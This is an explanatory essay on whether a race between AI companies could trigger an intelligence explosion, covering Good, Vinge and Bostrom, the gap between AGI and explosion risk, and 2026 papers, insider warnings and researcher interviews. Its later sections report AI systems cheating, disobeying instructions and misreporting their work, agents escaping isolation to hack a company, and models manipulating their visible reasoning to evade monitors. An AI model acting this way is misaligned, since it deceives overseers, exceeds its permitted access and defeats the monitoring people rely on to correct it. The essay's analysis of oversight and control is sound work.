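# The concern that a race between AI companies could set off an intelligence explosion

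## What the concern is and where it came from

The concern is that competition between AI companies could set off an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress happen in months. People who hold this view worry that companies could let AI systems do more and more of the research because that is the easiest way to keep up with each other. This could produce AI far smarter than people without any company or government deciding to build it.

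The argument depends on a few terms that people often confuse. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system could learn any desk job, from bookkeeping to contract law, about as well as a good new hire. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all of those tasks. A program that proves theorems better than any mathematician is not superintelligent if a competent manager can still run a company better than it can.

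*AI R&D automation* means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. It comes in degrees, and some of it dates back a decade. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, describes how researchers used AI in 2016 to find better algorithms for training neural networks and in 2022 to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case from a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. A participant from a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models of its time) was using internal AI tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

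In *recursive self-improvement*, AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI again, with little or no human work. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives the example of a model that trains its own successor from start to finish. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that this could happen within a year or two. He expected it first in a smaller model, since frontier models cost far more and depend on the hard work of many people.

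An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which this loop compresses years of AI progress into months or less. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* also uses the phrase this way, in summarising a September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. In an explosion, a company might make as much progress in four months as was made in the four years between the first ChatGPT, in November 2022, and the models of late 2026. Recursive self-improvement does not have to lead to an explosion, because the loop can run for years at an ordinary pace if every improvement makes the next one harder to find.

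Finally, a *race* is competition in which each developer expects to lose something large by being second, and so gives up caution for speed. For example, a developer is racing if it skips the last two months of safety tests because it thinks a rival is about to launch. The term excludes ordinary competition, such as two supermarkets undercutting each other's prices.

### The argument in five steps

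1. **Rivals compete for a prize that seems to go to the first.** "Seems" is enough, because a company that wrongly believes the winner takes everything will act on the belief all the same. The relevant evidence is what executives and officials say about coming second and what they do to avoid it. Game theory helps too, by working out when such a belief makes it rational to cut safety.

2. **Each rival gains by letting AI do its AI research.** Only a few thousand people work on frontier AI research, as GovAI notes, whereas a company can copy an AI system and run the copies side by side. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to make developers automate as fast as they can, even developers who dislike the consequences. Figures from inside the companies, on how much of the work AI does and where the research budget goes, are the best check on this.

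3. **Better AI speeds up that research.** Some speed-up is easy to believe. The argument needs a speed-up that compounds, with each round of improvement hastening the next by more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down. Growth models, controlled tests of AI on research tasks and measurements of productivity inside companies all bear on this. They may not settle it soon. At the 2025 workshop the experts split over whether progress would accelerate or level off, and each side could explain away the other's evidence. When models of the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for instance, one side could see a limit to their general intelligence and the other a fault in the software around them.

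4. **Human review shrinks because it costs time.** Suppose an AI system finishes an experiment in an hour and a person needs a day to check it. The checking now sets the pace, and a company that checks less moves faster. How companies have behaved when a safety test stood in the way of a launch is evidence here, and so are incidents in which AI systems did things that nobody had reviewed.

5. **Capability passes far beyond human level without a decision that it should.** Nobody has observed this, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of expert judgement, the goals that companies have announced, and past cases in which a model's abilities surprised the people who trained it.

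The concern depends on both rivalry between companies and a feedback loop in which AI research compounds. The feedback loop is a claim about the technology, while most of the argument is about how people behave under pressure. A sceptic who rejects the feedback loop can accept the rest and expect only a hectic and careless industry. A lone developer with no rivals might still start an intelligence explosion, but it could stop after each round and check the results.

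The argument also ends with the existence of superintelligence and stops short of catastrophe. Predicting loss of control, a state in which humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems, requires the further premise that nobody will have learned to control such a system in time. Someone optimistic about control could accept all five steps and look forward to the outcome.

### Where the two ideas came from

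The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the idea of a race between AI companies. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, includes a 1951 warning from Alan Turing that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime colleague of Turing's, described a specific mechanism in 1959 and gave it its lasting form in 1965.

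*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

The first step of this loop more or less follows from the definition. People designed the machine, and it is far better at design than they are, so it ought to be able to design a better machine than itself, unless no better design exists. The definition doesn't guarantee the later steps, though, because it doesn't specify how large each improvement will be or how long it will take. Progress could level off after a few rounds. Good assumed that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, an assumption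 that many people have since questioned, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked.

Good also assumed that a machine far beyond human level would not cost much more than a human-level one. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, because having children is an easier way to produce a human brain. Good accepted that it was easier, but replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost. He offered no calculation for the factor of two, and if the factor were a thousand, progress could stall at AGI for a long time. He also thought the ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive before the end of the twentieth century, which was wrong. His guess about its design has held up much better. He expected a very large artificial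 neural network that would learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement.

Good wrote little about control. He said the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but he did not estimate how likely that was. He suggested that the machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, though he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative. His argument does not involve rivals. He wanted the machine built quickly for everyone's sake, and wrote in his opening sentence that human survival depends on building it early.

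Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, introduced rivalry into the concern. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, quoted Good's passage and added that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge's "singularity" is the point at which machines of greater than human intelligence drive progress, creating still more intelligent machines on ever shorter time scales. He also gave an early version of the idea that superintelligence could arise without anyone deciding to create it. He thought the trigger would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers responsible, and imagined them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

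He argued that restraint would fail because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or "even artistic" advantage so compelling that forbidding such machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He believed that work would continue even if every government understood and feared the danger. He also argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable than a machine without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous one.

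Vinge concluded that bans on superhuman AI would fail because the advantage of building it was so large. That follows only if nobody can enforce a ban, which he took for granted. He did not ask how many parties could build it or whether inspectors could find them, and the bans he mentioned came from fiction. If only a handful of companies can afford the hardware, monitoring them is more manageable than his argument implies.

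He based his dates on the steady growth of computing power. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He also described how the forecast could fail. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers supposed, in which case the computers of 1992 could fall short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work it required, and no runaway would follow.

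Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, joined the two ideas that make up the modern concern. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) has a chapter on how fast an intelligence explosion would go, followed by one on whether the front-runner would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead big enough to dominate the world. A later chapter covers the race dynamic and its dangers. Good had described the explosion as a consequence of building the machine. In Bostrom's account, the prospect of an explosion also gives every project a reason to race, because a lead of a few months may become unbeatable if AI improves explosively. That hurry comes at the expense of safety work.

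Bostrom sketched a simple model of the race in which a team's performance depends on its ability and luck, minus a penalty for its safety precautions. If two teams are equally able and lucky, the less careful one wins. In the fable before his preface, some sparrows with no rivals set off to find an owl's egg, hoping to raise a helper, and put off working out how to tame an owl because it looks difficult. A race would give them another reason to put it off, even if they knew they should work it out first.

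He was much more cautious than Good or Vinge. He thought superintelligence "somewhat likely" to arrive this century, said his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and warned that many of his points were probably wrong. He also did not base his argument on growth curves, though he cited the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. One more jump of that size would make the economy double about every two weeks.

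The argument's weak point is its assumption that AI will be easy to improve. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher whose comments appear in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 28*, observed that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on AI having low "recalcitrance", Bostrom's word for resistance to improvement. Nobody could test that assumption in 2014. If recalcitrance is high, a front-runner's lead stays modest and the others can catch up, so coming second matters much less. That would weaken the case for a desperate race as well as the case for an explosion.

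By 2026, AI companies were including the feedback loop in their plans. Toner and colleagues note that OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called on the US government to build the capacity for "pacing" automated AI research, which means deliberately slowing it so that safety work can keep up. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has since examined their case. In August, according to GovAI, Anthropic reported that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic's safety policy now contains a threshold for the loop. The company will count it as met when AI capabilities advance, or look set to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research,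 and automation is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold (quoted in Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

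## How this differs from worries about AGI itself

AGI would be dangerous even if no intelligence explosion followed. One worry is misuse, since a terrorist group with no biologists could get expert help in designing a pathogen. Another is job loss, because employers could replace almost anyone who works at a computer with cheaper software. If a few companies own that software, they would receive the money that used to go to wages, and their owners could become more powerful than many governments. AGI might also have misaligned goals, which conflict with what people want. An AI trying to make as much money as possible would have reason to gain influence and stop anyone from switching it off. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, discusses these four risks and others, such as mass surveillance, in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a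 chapter of his *Keep the Future Human*.

Unlike an intelligence explosion, these problems don't require AI to improve AI. Millions of copies of a machine no cleverer than a good employee could cause them all.

| | Worry about AGI | Worry about an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI matches capable people across nearly all cognitive tasks | AI gets good enough at AI research for its own improvement to speed up |
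| Speed | Years, as employers, criminals and governments take it up | Months or less |
| Place | Out in society, mostly after release | Inside a company, perhaps before any release |
| Intention | Companies mean to build it, and users choose what to do with it | Companies mean to go faster, and superintelligence may follow without a decision |
| Remedy | Rules for products and how people use them | Oversight of research inside companies |

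Most worries about AGI begin when customers can use it. Misaligned goals are a partial exception, because an AGI could deceive its makers or copy itself to outside computers before anyone released it.

An intelligence explosion could run its course before customers had access to the systems driving it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, and 17 of them expected companies to keep the systems with the strongest research skills for internal use. Companies have a commercial reason to do so, since selling a system that excels at AI research would give their rivals the means to catch up.

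The worries about AGI also involve choices that people make knowingly. A manager who replaces a department with software knows what will happen to the department. In an intelligence explosion, letting the AI run another batch of experiments or dropping a review that has found nothing for a month could each look harmless, yet a few hundred such decisions could lead to superintelligence. Some companies have announced superintelligence as a goal, though, so they may not be very surprised by that outcome.

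The usual remedy for the risks of AGI is rules for products, such as a safety test before launch. These rules can make misuse harder, but Aguirre points out that built-in safeguards don't prevent job loss or concentrated power, since those come from people using the product in permitted ways. The rules also don't cover a model that a company never launches, so they might not apply to an intelligence explosion at all.

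### AGI without an explosion

Suppose a company builds AGI and sets 100,000 copies of it to work on AI research. The first generation makes the next one perform twice as well. The second faces harder problems and improves performance by only 50%, the third by 25%, and the gains continue to halve. Performance keeps rising, but it never reaches five times its starting level.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use the photocopier to show that a feedback loop can have very little effect. The Xerox 914 of 1959 saved researchers trips to the library, including the Xerox researchers who were designing the next photocopier. This was technically a feedback loop, but it fizzled out almost immediately. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that automated AI research would accelerate instead.

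If the gains fade, the company has AGI but not superintelligence, and all the worries about AGI remain. Some get worse as AI work gets cheaper. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report first published in June 2026, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work drops at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the result "cognitive industrialization" and expect it to some degree even if the best models stop improving. A criminal gang could then afford work that only the largest companies can pay for now.

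MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could pack a century of technological progress into a decade even without a feedback loop in AI research. They estimate that this would require the world's research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year. The estimate accounts for ideas getting harder to find as a field advances and for researchers duplicating each other's work when they work in parallel. In their conservative scenario, AI has caught up with human researchers, training runs have stopped growing, and other improvements come about 30% more slowly than today. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade, which in their model is enough for more than three centuries of progress.

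The result depends a lot on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse credit Phil Trammell with an alternative model, in which additional researchers help less and less because some experiments have to run one after another. The same ten-million-fold increase then yields only slightly more than a tenfold speed-up, even if ideas don't get harder to find. If they do get harder to find, a century of progress in a decade can no longer be counted on.

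Still, a speed-up well short of that would strain governments. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. An intelligence explosion would bring faster change than AGI alone, but AGI alone could bring change fast enough to cause serious mistakes.

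### An explosion before AGI

Suppose a company has a system that writes code, designs experiments and interprets the results better than any of its staff, but can't argue a case in court, manage a team or tell when a customer is about to leave. The system isn't AGI, but it could build a better AI researcher, which could build an even better one. If the gains compounded, AGI might arrive partway through the explosion, and better systems might surpass it within a few weeks. Anyone waiting for AGI before acting would have very little time left.

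AI could plausibly develop this kind of lopsided skill in AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most in fields that rely on reasoning and simulation, including computer science, and least where experiments are slow or expensive. Genewein and colleagues note that today's models are already superhuman in many respects but not general enough to count as AGI.

One objection is that AI research may require general ability. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. He thinks people will keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise. That could include noticing that a line of research has gone stale, or that two teams are solving the same problem. He cites software engineering, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but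 still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. Narayanan grants that research may not follow the same pattern. If it does, an AI specialised in research would spend much of its time waiting for people.

Another objection is that AI that improves AI needs some way to tell whether the new version is better. Genewein and colleagues regard this "evaluation problem" as one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, but it is much harder to check whether a model has become a wiser negotiator. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games, with no change to its underlying design. But each game gave it a clear score to aim at, and its abilities did not extend beyond board games.

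A system specialized in AI research might likewise keep improving at whatever it can measure and stay weak at everything else. Its ability to do AI research would then explode without leading to superintelligence. But finding ways to train and test new abilities is a large part of AI research, so a system far better than people at that research might well solve the evaluation problem too. An explosion before AGI therefore seems possible, but only if a system can excel at AI research before it has general ability, and its research later produces that ability.

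### Routes from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues place superintelligence far beyond AGI. They count a system as AGI if it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They describe superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, while taking perhaps a tenth of the time. A system at expert level in everything would fall between the two. They outline four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which AI developers could follow at the same time.

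The simplest route to greater intelligence is scaling, which means using more computing power and data. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware provides 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Ten years of that would multiply effective compute by ten billion. Of the three trends, spending most obviously depends on competition. If it stopped growing and the other two trends continued, the ten-year increase would still be about three-million-fold. Scaling could therefore continue without a race, but much more slowly. Nobody knows how much each increase in compute would raise intelligence, and developers may run short of good data, energy or money before the ten years are up.

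Another route is a paradigm shift, such as a new kind of model that learns from far less data. Such discoveries are nearly impossible to forecast. Companies in a race fund more attempts, but a university group or a company with no serious rivals could also make one.

Superintelligence could also come from large groups of AGIs, none of them much cleverer than a person. Groups of people already do things that no individual can, and groups of AIs would have some advantages over them. An AI chief executive could, in a fairly literal sense, talk to every employee. The workforce could grow very quickly. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and training and hiring them took decades. A company could increase the number of AIs doing its research 18-fold within hours by moving computing power from other work, or within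 weeks if it had to install new chips.

Genewein and colleagues think such groups might form without anyone designing them, as AI services trade with each other. In that case, superintelligence would emerge in the economy after the AIs are released, without any AI doing AI research. Ordinary competition among businesses that use AI could be enough to cause this, even without a race between developers.

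The last route is recursive self-improvement, which Genewein and colleagues divide into three kinds. AI can write better code and designs for its successors. It can produce better training data for them, as AlphaZero did by playing games against itself. Groups of AI systems can also divide up their work and use the resources this saves to grow and specialise further. This route is the most likely to produce an explosion, because each improvement can make the next one come sooner. It doesn't require a race, since a single developer could start the loop.

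So a race isn't necessary for any of the four routes. It can speed up scaling by attracting money, but more importantly, it makes developers less likely to stop. Genewein and colleagues list a deliberate slowdown, perhaps after an accident or a public backlash, as one thing that could delay progress, but they warn that economic pressure and competition between countries may override it. A developer in a race would hesitate to pause, even after its AI did something alarming, unless it believed the others would pause too.

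### Whether the distinction holds up

Aguirre sees very little gap between AGI and superintelligence. He expects three forces to push AI past human level: competition between developers, competition between users who have to keep up with one another, and AGI's ability to improve itself. People would only have to ask it to improve itself, or fail to stop it. He concludes that nobody should build AGI under present conditions.

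He also thinks the race to AGI is dangerous before any explosion begins. In his analysis, a race can end in four ways: someone stops it by agreement or force, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. He doubts that one side could win peacefully, because a nuclear-armed government that saw a rival about to gain permanent control would have strong reasons to sabotage or attack it first. That danger depends on what governments believe about AGI, even if they are wrong.

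The last step looks so short to Aguirre partly because he defines AGI as more capable than humans, which makes it better than people at designing AI from the day it exists. AGI that only matched capable people would need an advantage in numbers or speed, and its gains could still fade. Aguirre says that the step to superintelligence is "not a law of nature". He thinks people could prevent it if AGI had only a few owners and they felt no pressure to race. That is a substantial concession, because it means that the number of developers and the pressure on them can determine whether AGI leads to superintelligence.

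Genewein and colleagues challenge the distinction on different grounds. They place AGI and superintelligence on one continuum, using a theoretical measure called the Legg-Hutter score. It averages a system's performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, giving simpler tasks more weight. The human level is not a special point on this scale. They suggest that society may go through a series of transformations rather than a single leap when AGI arrives. Narayanan doesn't expect a sudden break either, but his reason is that people will remain a bottleneck.

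If they are right, no clear gap separates AGI from the intelligence explosion. The two still differ in mechanism. Progress can speed up even on a smooth curve, and it matters whether AI's own research is causing the speedup and whether people still check each new version before it helps build the next. Two companies with equally capable models could differ on both counts.

Narayanan draws a similar line, although he thinks the evidence so far does not show that an explosion is close. He believes people can stay in control without supervising every task, as long as they can step in at enough points in the process. He worries about a closed loop in which AI builds its successors without people. He thinks regulating that loop is more important and more tractable than regulating superintelligence itself or limiting how much computing power developers use.

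The distinction affects what governments should monitor and restrict. If AGI arrives and research gains fade, governments will mostly need employment policy, competition law and rules against misuse. Inspectors inside the companies would find that the feedback loop in AI research was slowing down. If an AI that specialises in AI research comes first, rules that apply at launch could take effect only after the intelligence explosion was over. The IFP researchers found better evidence that AI companies are moving quickly towards fully automating their research than for any estimate of how much this would accelerate progress, but they still thought some preparation was justified.

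In the paper that GovAI summarises, Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors mostly recommend ways to oversee work that customers never see. They want auditors based inside frontier companies, and regular reports on how much of the research AI does and how the companies divide their research budgets. They also suggest a limit on how fast capabilities grow, isolated networks for automated research, and a way to shut down high-stakes experiments. A government could adopt all these measures and still let companies sell AGI, which Aguirre would not allow them to build.

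According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, both the EU AI Act and a White House national security memorandum highlight AI that autonomously develops better AI as a key concern. To tell whether this was happening, officials would need to know how quickly a company's unreleased models were improving and how much of that improvement earlier models had produced.

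## What pioneers and company insiders say

Governments mostly have to rely on AI companies to learn how fast unreleased models are improving. CSET, the Georgetown centre that held the July 2025 workshop, notes that evidence on AI R&D automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Company insiders, and the scientists who invented the methods these companies use, are therefore important witnesses. Many of them say that an intelligence explosion is possible, but fewer say that a race would cause it.

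### The September 2026 paper

The most detailed warning is *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper by Hinton, Bengio and 20 co-authors. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Co-author Andrew Barto later won it for helping to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. At least five of the 22 have posts at AI companies. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, where the economist Anton Korinek also works. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor, is also Meta's vice president of AI research, and that the authors wrote in a personal capacity.

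The pioneers and company insiders claim that automated research could set off an intelligence explosion, and they are careful to say "could". Some coverage was less careful. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, wrote that they say self-improving models "will create" one, though the article also lists their doubts.

The paper focuses on software because it has the fastest feedback loop. A better chip takes years to help, since someone must first manufacture it and build data centres to house it, but a company can use a better model in its own research almost at once.

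The GovAI paper's supplement estimates how large an automated research workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million automated researchers. The supplement allows for a tenfold error in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million.

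The calculation assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. It also uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, which would leave none for customers. But a thousandth of the central estimate would still be 20,000 researchers, and frontier companies now employ only thousands. The authors suggest that the number of researchers could matter a lot, because they think progress would slow dramatically if the companies had a tenth as many.

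They expect much of the automation within a few years. Since 2024, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to carry out research projects that last several months. They call this extrapolation tentative. They also point out that today's systems sometimes cheat, disobey instructions and misreport their own work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can finish in hours or days.

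Four things could hold back an explosion even after full automation, and the authors have much better evidence on some than on others:

- **Diminishing returns.** Historical data suggest that progress would speed up even though new ideas keep getting harder to find, which is how the authors arrive at a scenario in which a year's progress eventually takes about five weeks. They admit that the data are limited and the model simplified.
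- **Compute and data.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the available data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. If small experiments reliably predict what works at large scale, it could. The authors don't know which is true. They think data will be a smaller problem in AI research, where a system can test a change and measure the result, than in biology, where feedback is slow and expensive.
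- **Tasks that AI can't do.** A theoretical model suggests that automation could outrun these bottlenecks if it advances fast enough in both software and hardware. Nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation.
- **Work that takes time.** A frontier training run can last three months or more. Companies might get around this by improving the same model repeatedly after its initial training, but the authors found no direct evidence on how far that would take them.

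They conclude that a coherent path to an explosion exists and fits the evidence. This conclusion is fairly modest, since the evidence also fits a speed-up that fades. They say that AI has not yet raised researchers' productivity enough to start an explosion, although the newest systems are probably getting close.

The authors are more worried about what would follow. Society might not adapt in time, because AI can speed up some threats more than the defences against them. AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject every dose of a vaccine. Computer security is more balanced, because attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of AI.

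People could also lose control of the systems. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could then interfere with the training of its successors. The paper cites the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation got onto the internet and hacked another company. It says that, at worst, loss of control could end in human extinction.

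Their remaining worry is that an intelligence explosion could concentrate power. Courts, legislatures, competitors and foreign governments can restrain a person or organisation only as long as it can't vastly outthink them. An explosion could turn a small military lead into a decisive one. Within a country, a leader who had automated the main functions of the state would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

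They also give reasons why the outcome might be better than they fear. AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it surpassed humans in general, which would give people time to respond. Experiments, supply chains and regulation would still delay new technology. AI could also speed up safety research, and if its capabilities spread quickly, no single actor would have them to itself for long.

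The paper ends with three priorities for governments. The first is to find out what is happening inside the companies. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies should report. The paper proposes placing auditors in the companies. One model for this is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants.

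The next priority is being able to slow or constrain automated research. The authors see a danger in this too, since a government could use such powers to hold back every company except its favourite. They also want countries to share information about incidents, run war games and make clear in advance how they would try to deter each other from scaling up automated research.

The last priority is to prepare society for the effects. They recommend emergency plans, better medical defences against engineered diseases, and safeguards to keep governments' own AI within the law. Such safeguards can take years to set up, so governments that wait for an intelligence explosion to begin would be too late.

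### Who blames the race

The paper says little about competition. It mentions that automating research would give a company "a major competitive edge", and that competitive pressure is a reason to develop ways of verifying any agreement to slow down. It also warns that a country might attack first if it expected a rival to gain a decisive lead. But most of its argument would apply just as well to a company with no rivals.

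Hinton and Bengio have criticised competition more directly elsewhere. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told The New York Times that the company had been a good steward of the technology until Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine and threatened Google's main business. He thought the resulting contest might be impossible to stop. In March 2023, Bengio signed an open letter that described AI developers as locked in "an out-of-control race". Both objected to the rush to build and release more powerful models, at a time when AI did little of the research itself.

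The feedback loop has since become more prominent in their warnings. Hinton wrote on X on 3 October 2026 that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently begun to believe it might happen soon, according to 董's article *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* on a Chinese financial news site.

Both men also signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The statement mentions neither a race nor AI that improves itself, so signing it is evidence of concern about superintelligence but not of agreement about how it would arise. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion was impossible could have signed it if they thought companies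 might reach superintelligence some other way.

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, quotes the post's opening lines, in which Coxon said that neither company was acting responsibly and added: "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Hopkins reports that the post had 104 million views and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly endorsed the warning.

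Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", a remark quoted by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That would be the end of 2027, sooner than the September paper's tentative date for automating research projects that last several months. Coxon's forecast requires more to go wrong, but the two are compatible, because companies could lose control of an AI that still needed people for its longest projects.

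Pachocki's view falls between Coxon's and the paper's. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay that OpenAI published two days before Coxon resigned, he recalls a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague saw the first promising results from a new way of training models to reason. They stayed at the office, trying to absorb the idea that they would see machines smarter than themselves in their lifetime. He now expects, based on OpenAI's internal results, that progress will continue into recursive self-improvement.

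Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, worries mainly that people will not be able to tell what AI systems are doing. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) quotes him describing modern AI as "grown more than designed". Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers read these steps for signs of deception or other bad behaviour. Pachocki says this check is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

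Training can make the problem worse. If developers penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it may learn to leave out the incriminating parts and behave just as badly. 华侨网's *很不幸，我们造出了“异星心智”* (2026), a Chinese translation of the essay with an editor's note, says this was OpenAI's main reason for hiding the reasoning of its o1-preview model from users. OpenAI would have had to police any reasoning the public could read. Many people had assumed the company mainly wanted to stop rivals from copying the model.

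Pachocki's essay presents competition as an obstacle to caution. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become normal until developers agree on a shared safety standard. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki says that OpenAI would hold back further scaling by itself if necessary, but that it can't solve the problem alone and international coordination is also needed. In the Chinese translation, the editor stresses that this was a personal view and that OpenAI had not announced any halt.

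Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, also gives an example of how a misunderstanding between racing companies could make things worse. Leaked details of changes to the design of OpenAI's models looked even more alarming than the changes were. He thinks Pachocki rushed to explain the changes because rivals might otherwise start a "race to the bottom" on monitorability. A rival that thought OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning might give it up too, even if OpenAI had not.

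### Interviews with 25 researchers

The people who publish essays or resign in public may not be typical of the field. For a study published in 2026, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers anonymously for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Twenty identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

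Their reasons were mostly about speed. In 18 interviews, the researcher said automated research would make other risks worse by bringing every dangerous capability closer. In 17, the researcher worried that laws, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Only three raised the conflict between commercial incentives and safety. Six worried about concentrated power, including one former company researcher who expected that whichever developer first automated its research would gain permanent control over the future of AI.

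These numbers give little support to the idea that researchers see the race as the main problem. But the interviewers asked open questions and counted the topics that came up, so the three are only the people who happened to mention the conflict. Others described competitive behaviour without calling it a safety problem. Twelve said companies might withhold their best research models to keep an advantage, and a professor from China expected that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

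Competition could also push companies towards openness. In ten interviews, financial pressure came up as a reason to release the models. A startup founder thought companies were less likely to keep models secret than people assume, because they have to show investors growing revenue to raise another $20 billion every year. Even so, only four of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to release such models to the public.

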